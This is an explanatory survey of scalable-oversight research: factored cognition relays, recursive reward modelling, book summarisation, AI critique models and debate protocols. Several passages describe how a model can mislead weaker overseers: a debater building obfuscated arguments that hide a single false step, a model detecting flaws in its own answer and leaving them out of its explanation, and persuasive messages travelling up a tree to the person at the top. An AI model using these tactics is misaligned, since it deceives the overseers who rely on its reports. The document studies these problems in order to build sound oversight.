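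Some subjects allow much better checks. A random test catches a wrong matrix product (the result of multiplying two tables of numbers) at least half the time, wherever the error is, so a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests. But most arguments have no test like that, and Hugh's spot checks could easily miss one bad step among a million. Debate is meant to solve this by giving an opponent a reason to point out the bad step.

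### People who each saw a fragment

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could work this way. It called the general idea factored cognition, which means splitting a complex problem into parts that people or models can each solve without knowing about the rest.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which programmers worked in sequence on problems that need both a mathematical idea and working code. Each programmer had ten minutes before handing a shared document and the code to someone new. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

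The longest relay had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but a one-line bug remained at the end because the program had become too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Things went better when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

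The relay was closer to an explanation chain than to Hugh's tree, since each player had to take over what the last one had understood. The players' abilities varied, but they weren't deliberately ordered from strong to weak, so much of the difficulty came from handing work over. This difficulty is the fixed term per link in the earlier formula, and here it was large. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced, that most of the work came from a few people spread over many problems, and that nobody rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Ten minutes was also very short for problems of this size.

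Ought (2020) then tried having people check arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

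With the settings that worked best, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, using arguments with about four steps each. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, taking the median judgement and requiring at least 75% confidence, the judges would have accepted six true claims and four false ones. Different judges often estimated the same step very differently. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance, so the arguments carried some information, but it's hard to say how much.

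The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

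Other claims depended on a whole passage. In one review, a paragraph listing the small miseries of a character called Ruth made the film sound good, although no single sentence said so. Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like this. They might, but someone still has to read the whole paragraph to see what needs explaining, and a judge who sees only a fragment can't.

### Whether hard problems come apart

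Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the whole approach before Ought ran these experiments. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains his 2018 objections and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a huge organisation of decent people who each work for one day and pass messages around, without anyone understanding the whole. He calls it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. Just as the man in the room can take part in a Chinese conversation without understanding it, these people could take part in a harmful plan without realising, because their good judgement applies only to what they understand.

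Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without computing the enormous table of numbers that would describe this fully. In his scenario, each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He could see only one way for any number of these workers to invent the method, which was to carry out the steps of some intelligent program that none of them understood, with no more control over it than a dog trained to operate a computer.

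Christiano replied that particular optimisation pressures, not size alone, make a system untrustworthy, and he hoped to combine weak, safe agents without introducing those pressures. He accepted that the plan fails if the workers end up running a dangerous search they don't understand. He thought the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up, and he wanted to settle it by experiment, although inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Inventing algorithms is no longer far beyond machine learning, so researchers could now try something close to Yudkowsky's test.

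The strongest model in a chain already has the answer, though, so people only have to understand the method, not invent it. People can learn many ideas that they would never have thought of. Hessian-free optimisation took specialists to invent, but a student with enough calculus can follow it. Splitting the explanation won't remove the need to learn calculus, which takes longer than a day. But Yudkowsky understood the one-day limit to come from the need for many training examples, so someone who only wants to understand one finished answer can take a year over it.

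In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued from ordinary working life that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems. For example, he expects a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a worse contract together than an owner with legal training would write alone. Companies would gain a lot from solving this problem but haven't. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets split some problems very well. But a method meant to work for every hard problem needs nearly all of them to split, along with all their parts, and one part that can't be split can be enough to spoil the result. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that ten people designing a device had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. In the engineer's view, a hundred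 people with a tenth of the time each would have got nowhere.

Defenders replied that copies of one model would have less reason to compete than employees do. They added that developers could work out a good way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each new worker. Wentworth accepted the second point as a real difference, but wanted people to test such methods on humans first. He was less impressed by the first, because most people in bureaucracies already mean well. He worried more about which messages travel up the tree. If a worker far down writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, others may pass it on because it sounds convincing, whether or not it's true. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top could be extremely persuasive, and the person there would struggle to tell them from good explanations.

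Wentworth's examples are good evidence that splitting work makes it harder, but weaker evidence of how much harder it has to be. Lawyers and business owners do produce usable contracts together. An explainer can also leave a part whole if it can't be split, as long as the reader has time to study it.

### Decomposition in language models

Even if a problem can be split, a large tree has many places for errors to occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that this difficulty can be overcome. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has practically no chance of completing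 it without a mistake.

The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. Several copies answered independently, until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes. If each copy is right with probability p, a lead of k votes picks the right move with a probability of at least:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

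With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the system solves the whole puzzle correctly about 99.9% of the time. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same success rate. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and the copies don't all make the same mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps attracted repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds. They reduced the problem by throwing away badly formatted or very long answers, which were often signs of confusion. If most copies share a misconception, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. The 41 relay players might have caught their bug with a check at every step. But Ought's judges had mostly misread the argument, and they wouldn't have learned from voting what was missing from it.

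The researchers also supplied the strategy themselves, to test whether models could carry out a plan separately from whether they could find one. So the result answers the worry about accumulating errors much better than it answers Yudkowsky's objection. It also shows how little a list of correct steps can explain, since reading a million moves would not help anyone understand the puzzle. The familiar explanation takes a few lines. To move 20 disks, you move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the 19 on top of it, using the same method for the smaller stacks. This explanation is also a decomposition, but it shows why the moves work.

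Language models seem to work better on small pieces. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models given several tasks at once fail at ones they can solve separately, and do so more often than their separate error rates predict. As the number of tasks grows, models reason less about each one. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect in long repetitive outputs, where errors build up and accuracy eventually collapses. Splitting the output into shorter parts resets the build-up.

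Splitting a task into too many steps can also increase errors. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a task as a choice among many possible answers and shows that the error rate grows as a power of the number of options. Replacing one large choice with several smaller ones can therefore reduce errors, up to an optimal number of steps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a choice among K options goes wrong with probability 0.0005 × √K. One choice among a million options fails half the time. Six successive choices among ten options identify the same answer and fail about 0.9% of the time. Twenty choices between two options also cover a million possibilities, but fail about 1.4% of the time, because the extra steps add more errors than the smaller choices remove.

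Coordination itself adds work, as Wentworth would expect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 arrangements of AI agents and finds that the number of reasoning turns grows rapidly with the number of agents. Teams with a hybrid structure needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

The closest recent relative of iterated amplification is probably the recursive language model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model use a program to search a long text, cut it into pieces and pass them to further calls of itself. The model could then handle texts more than ten times longer than it could otherwise read. On four tasks with long texts, GPT-5 used this way scored a median of 26% higher than with a method that repeatedly condenses the text, at a similar cost. These experiments used only one level of recursion by default, whereas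 Hugh's tree is endless. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that recursion can also lead to redundant calls, broken formatting and very long running times.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to make such calls themselves. Each call opens a separate workspace for a subproblem and returns only the answer, without the steps that led to it. This keeps the calling model's workspace short, which is much of the benefit, but a person who receives the final answer has even less access to the reasons for it. For such a system to explain its answers, developers would have to save the separate workspaces, work out which ones matter, and let the person open those in an order that makes sense.

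## Recursive reward modelling and the summarising of whole books

Iterated amplification trains a model to copy answers that a person has put together with help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method in which the person only has to judge answers. Like RLHF, it trains an agent to score well with a reward model. The person never has to show the agent how to do the task, so the agent can become better at it than the person.

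Reward modelling stops working once the person can't tell good results from bad ones. Leike and colleagues cite machine code, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take a long time to appear. In their solution, recursive reward modelling, people first train agents on easier tasks, then use those agents to help them judge the next one.

### The argument as an induction

The first agent, A1, does work that a person can judge unaided. After training, A1 helps the person judge A2's work, then A2 helps judge A3's, and so on. Suppose the goal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Assessing whole novels would take people far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar, describes how the characters develop and comments on the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, so they can also judge how well the helper does them.

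Leike and colleagues compare the case for trusting the later agents to a proof by induction, which would go roughly like this:

- **Base case:** a person can judge A1's work well enough for training to make A1 trustworthy.
- **Step:** if one agent is trustworthy, a person with its help can judge the next agent's work well enough for training to make that one trustworthy too.

If both hold, every agent in the series is trustworthy. But in a mathematical induction the step holds exactly, whereas here each agent will make some mistakes, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. A simple formula shows why this matters:

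error of agent k = c × (error of agent k − 1) + d

Here d is the error that each round of training adds, and c is how strongly the helper's errors carry over. Suppose d is 2% and A1 starts with an error of 2%. If c is 0.5, the error never reaches 4%, however many agents there are. If c is 1, the tenth agent has an error of 20%, and if c is 1.2, about 52%. Leike and colleagues suggest using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for mistakes, which would amount to keeping c below 1. Nobody knows what c would be for very capable agents.

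The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks a novel for plagiarism, the agent may learn to copy its best scenes from other books. One agent could list things to check and another could look for omissions, but this works only if the second agent notices what is missing.

When people train A10, they do only a small part of the judging and leave most of the details to other agents. They read A9's report on A10's work, so the answer reaches them over two links, and the second, from A9 to people, has a wide capability gap. The plan relies on A9's job being much narrower than A10's. If it works, people can be assured that A10 does what they want, but they understand a particular answer only as far as A9's report explains it.

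### Whether judging is easier than doing

The induction step assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can quickly check a Sudoku solution that took a long time to find, or see whether a site like Instagram works, even though its code took a team of engineers years to write. Leike says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that when a model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

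Leike and colleagues also appeal to the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Such problems belong to a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them are harder to solve than to check. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, which excludes problems like choosing a good economic policy.

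Leike and colleagues admit that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Someone told only that 8,051 is not a prime number has to do as much work to check this as to find it out independently. If the answer also explains that 8,051 = 83 × 97, checking it takes one multiplication. Leike and colleagues think explanations are typically easier to judge than to produce, so asking for one usually makes the assumption hold again. This is encouraging for explanation chains, although few explanations are as easy to check as a multiplication.

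Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that delegation often works badly because the results are too hard to judge. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or water bottle, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the things, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate safety research to AI, because they don't know what to pay attention to. Adding more layers of delegation would repeat the problem at every layer.

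Sometimes people can't tell who did a good job even after they see the outcome. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test in advance. When the product fails, the worker who made one connector still can't tell whether the connector caused the failure.

One reply is that Wentworth attacks a stronger claim than the one people make. A buyer who can't spot the flaws in a refrigerator couldn't build a better one, so judging may still be easier than doing. That is fair, but the induction needs people's judgement to be good enough, and judging can be easier than doing and still be too hard for them.

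A better reply is that people can reject whatever they can't check. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, but a customer who needs one that stops can insist on a program simple enough that it obviously will. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that this policy doesn't protect against the dangerous results, where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something.

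How well this works therefore depends heavily on what the person has to check. A person can usually confirm that a program has a particular security hole once somebody has described it, but it is far harder to confirm that the program has none, which is what someone relying on it wants to know. Helpers can look for holes and describe each one for the person to check, but the person still has to trust that the helpers didn't miss any.

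### Whole books in a few hundred tokens

OpenAI tried a form of recursive reward modelling on a task that people can judge only slowly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels. People working on the project took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as they took to do one of the small tasks the researchers gave them instead.

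A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, then groups of up to eight of the resulting summaries, until a single summary covered the book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave some of the story so far. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and chose the better of two summaries it had written. A reward model learned from these choices.

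The table shows how little text could remain after each level of summarising a typical book. The totals are calculated from the researchers' length limits and given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Level | Number of texts | Tokens in each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the book | about 200 | about 600 | about 120,000 |
| Summaries of passages | about 200 | up to 128 | up to 25,600 |
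| Summaries of those | about 20 | up to 192 | up to 3,840 |
| Next level | about 3 | up to 384 | up to 1,152 |
| Whole book | 1 | up to 384 | up to 384 |

This is a real chain, in which each summary has to make sense to a reader who sees none of the levels below it. But the same model works at every level, so there is no capability gap between levels, and any loss comes from compression and the model's mistakes.

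The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single level, which the researchers attributed to accumulating errors. Errors could accumulate partly because the people judging summaries during training compared each one only with the text the model had just read, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary could earn a high mark. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let the judges consult the book, but the models of the time could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, and consulting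 the book would have made the judges' work harder.

Judgments also became less reliable at higher levels, because people agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on all levels did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

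Some mistakes began in the lowest-level summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw the passage without enough of the surrounding chapter and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Someone judging a higher-level summary, and reading only the summaries beneath it, would have had no reason to doubt this.

In other cases, the book's main point could be lost even if each summary was reasonable. A mystery may depend on a detail that looks trivial until the last chapter, and a love affair may develop through hints too slight to include in any chapter summary. Readers complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

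One of the model's summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* shows how badly the pieces could fit together. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. The summary said that the crash killed Mo, Finn's best friend, and later had Mo watching her mother at a wedding. A careful reader might have guessed that the story had a ghost, but would have thought it was Mo. Readers gave this summary 2 out of 7.

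The model also added details that were not in the text. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, including Voldemort's, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". It relied on what it already knew about the book instead of the text it was given. An explainer in a chain could likewise fill a gap in what it receives with something familiar that the next reader finds easy to believe.

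Wu and colleagues also tested how much a reader could learn from the summaries by having another model use them to answer questions about books and films. That model did better with summaries from one level below the top than with the final summaries. In a sample of 100 questions, the final summaries contained a correct answer to only 10. The researchers then added the question to the instructions at every level, so that the summarising model could keep whatever was relevant, and the final summaries contained correct answers to 29. This was an informal check, but it suggests that an explanation chain should pass P's questions up to M4 before M4 starts explaining. The drawback is that every new question means going through the whole book again.

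Someone with all the summaries can often trace an isolated claim back to the passage it came from and find where an error entered. Tracing an omission is harder, because nothing in the final summary shows where to look. Current models can read a whole novel at once and would probably avoid most of GPT-3's confusions, but any summary this short still has to leave out nearly everything in the book.

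### Models that point out flaws

OpenAI next trained models to help judges by writing critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was really a video game. People found about 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. They also found 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries.

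Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The models may have detected flaws they didn't describe. In a chain, M4 could then detect possible flaws in its answer but leave them out of E4, and nobody further down the chain would learn of them.

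*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred a model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had marked as flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into a mistake. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

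If an answer is too hard to judge, its critique may be too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed critiquing the critiques, then critiquing those in turn. (This is a different Wen from the one whose team studied RLHF.) Two people answer a question, and others write critiques that compare the two answers and give a verdict. The next person compares two of these critiques and can still see the original answers, and so on. Each comparison is meant to be easier than the one before.

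Thirty-two graduates tried this on exam questions. On school mathematics, individual answers were right 66% of the time, critiques 83%, critiques of critiques 91%, and critiques of those 94%. But most of the improvement came from having more people try. A majority vote among seven separate answers, which took about as much work as one verdict at the last stage, was right 86% of the time. A vote among three critiques of critiques reached 91%, so the last stage gained fewer than two of the 64 questions over that vote.

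The researchers then had people judge a model's answers to harder questions. On the mathematics questions, people alone were right 44% of the time and the larger of two models 63%. People who compared two of that model's answers reached 69%. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70%, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66%. People therefore improved on the model, but most of the gain came from comparing answers. The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, and people most need critiques to help with the questions a model consistently gets wrong.

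When models did all the critiquing, they mostly failed to improve on their first answers. One model, Qwen2.5 14B, was almost always right when both of the answers it compared were correct. It was right only about 55% of the time when one was wrong and about 1% when both were wrong, and further levels of critique barely changed either figure. These were small models, and stronger ones may do better. But if M3 and M2 judge only what they receive, they are unlikely to correct an answer that M4 consistently gets wrong.

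### Checking an answer after seeing it

The person at the end of a chain has to judge an answer that a capable model already supports. Recchia and colleagues, whose participants grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, ran two studies of this situation. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored the same.

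In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with an older model, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, which was still below the model's own. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't improve their overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. The researchers offered the last 39 participants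 a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer, but they also became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can rest on five true claims and one false one, and someone who confirms the five may feel they have checked the answer. An explanation that breaks an argument into many simple steps gives P more true claims to confirm, so it could worsen this problem unless P checks the steps the answer depends on.

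An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging: people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know, and it doesn't help with questions that no person can answer.

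Ten other people answered the second study's questions by searching the web without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that seeing the model's answer lowered the best researchers' scores, but a larger study could test this by asking people to give their own answer before reading the model's.

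## Debate between models before a weaker judge

A person who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge a critique of it either. In debate, a second model has a reason to expose a bad critique, the first model can reply, and the exchange goes on until it reaches a point that the person can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game like this:

1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
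2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. Neither has to lie, since both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true for a given judge, training should push both models towards honesty, because a lie gives the opponent an easy way to win.

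After training, developers can stop running debates and ask the model for its answer directly. Users would then have some assurance from how the model was trained, but they would see no arguments. To use debate in an explanation chain, someone would have to run a new debate about the answer that needs explaining.

### One path through a huge argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination on factors such as weather and price, but the debate covers only the points the two models dispute. If both are strong players, Alice's choice of the passport objection suggests that she had no better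 one.

A small counting problem shows the method more exactly. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute:

- Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
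- Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
- Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second of these.
- Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes 15.

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice's numbers for the two halves must add up to her earlier total, so whenever that total is false, at least one of those numbers is false too. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first million numbers would take about twenty rounds.

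### What the complexity result says

To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual mathematical stand-in for "fast enough to be practical". If a single model may show H a solution, H can decide the problems in NP, such as whether a network has a round trip through every point. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives all his possible replies. With more turns, Alice can win if the following is true of the question q:

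There is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a statement x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

Every problem in the class PSPACE takes this form for some choice of H. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, even if the time grows exponentially. Examples include counting the primes in an enormous range and working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. The theorem therefore implies that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from a debate with polynomially many turns, if both sides play optimally.

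Optimal play is a very strong assumption, because it requires Alice and Bob to always find the best statement, however much computing that takes. In the prime example, Bob had to know which half of the range Alice had miscounted, which is easy for 16 numbers but hopeless if the range extends to numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without mistakes. The method for checking a long simulation, which resembles the one for primes, works only if each step has a fixed outcome. If chance plays a part, a dishonest Alice can pick outcomes that are each plausible but together almost impossible. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

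"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with machines, which used pictures of handwritten digits. A small network judged which digit a picture showed after seeing six of its pixels. With random pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. Letting the liar change its answer during the game reduced this to 74.4%. The players couldn't lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested whether opponents choose useful evidence, not whether a judge can follow an argument.

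### A flaw that nobody can find

In practice, Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that this happened when people debated physics problems before human judges. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

A little logic shows how Alice can bring it about on purpose. Suppose she wants to defend the false claim that a bridge design is safe. She picks some statement A that neither debater can check and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then argues:

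- A is true.
- If A is true, the bridge is safe.

These two statements imply that the bridge is safe. Since it isn't, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is the "if" statement, and otherwise it is the other. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false.) But neither debater can tell which is false. Alice can defend each statement by splitting it in a similar way. After ten levels she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. Bob has to choose a branch at each level, so he reaches the false statement in about one debate in a thousand.

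A judge might find that argument odd, but Alice can use a more natural one in a similar way. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If a number is the product of two enormous primes, Alice can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can run a test and know that she is wrong. But Bob would have to find a factor to know which range to dispute, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the number is large enough.

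Judges can't simply reject long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, because honest arguments are often like that too. Checking individual steps rarely reveals which arguments are obfuscated, because nearly every step in those is also right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few flaws in it. This excludes much of what experts know. An engineer may have good reason, partly from experience, to be 90% confident in a design without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check line by line.

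Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since a tree of subquestions may contain some that no model can answer. The problem can arise even when M4 is honest, because M4 could give a long argument containing a mistake that neither M4 nor M3 can find.

### Writing everything out, or giving odds

One reply is to make Alice commit to her whole argument in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which an honest model needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with far more computing power. Alice writes out every step in a form that the judge could check. Bob has time to check them all, so a flaw can't stay hidden. If he finds a wrong step, he points to it, and the judge examines only that step.

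The full argument must be short enough to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program, where Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an argument is short in a form that AI models can judge, the version for people may be far too long for the AI to produce.

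Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid writing everything out by changing Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge.

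Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and loses if she is wrong. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still give her overall claim a probability of zero, because he knows that one of the subclaims it depends on is false. Alice therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw, even though nobody has found it.

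But Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ (rho), such that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. Overturning the claim takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. Its ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong.

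The protocol saves the most work compared with writing everything out when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. It is therefore better suited to arguments that accumulate evidence than to long proofs, though Lean can check proofs without it. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim herself. The formula for Bob's computing needs contains 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so Alice can offer only a handful at once. Going from five to ten raises this factor from about 33,000 to about a billion.

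If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. They revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

### Experiments up to 2024

In most of the early experiments, the judge couldn't see some of the information the debaters had. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used skilled human debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't bring the same benefit. Akbir Khan and colleagues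 (2024) found that debates between stronger models did help weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

But when Zachary Kenton and others let the judge see everything in 2024, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains had probably come from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that debate would help an explanation chain, where the receiver, M3, can read all of M4's answer but has trouble following it.

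### The 2026 experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem labels the solution right or wrong. The experiments used three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge's labels were scored with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by roughly 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no difference for the other two.

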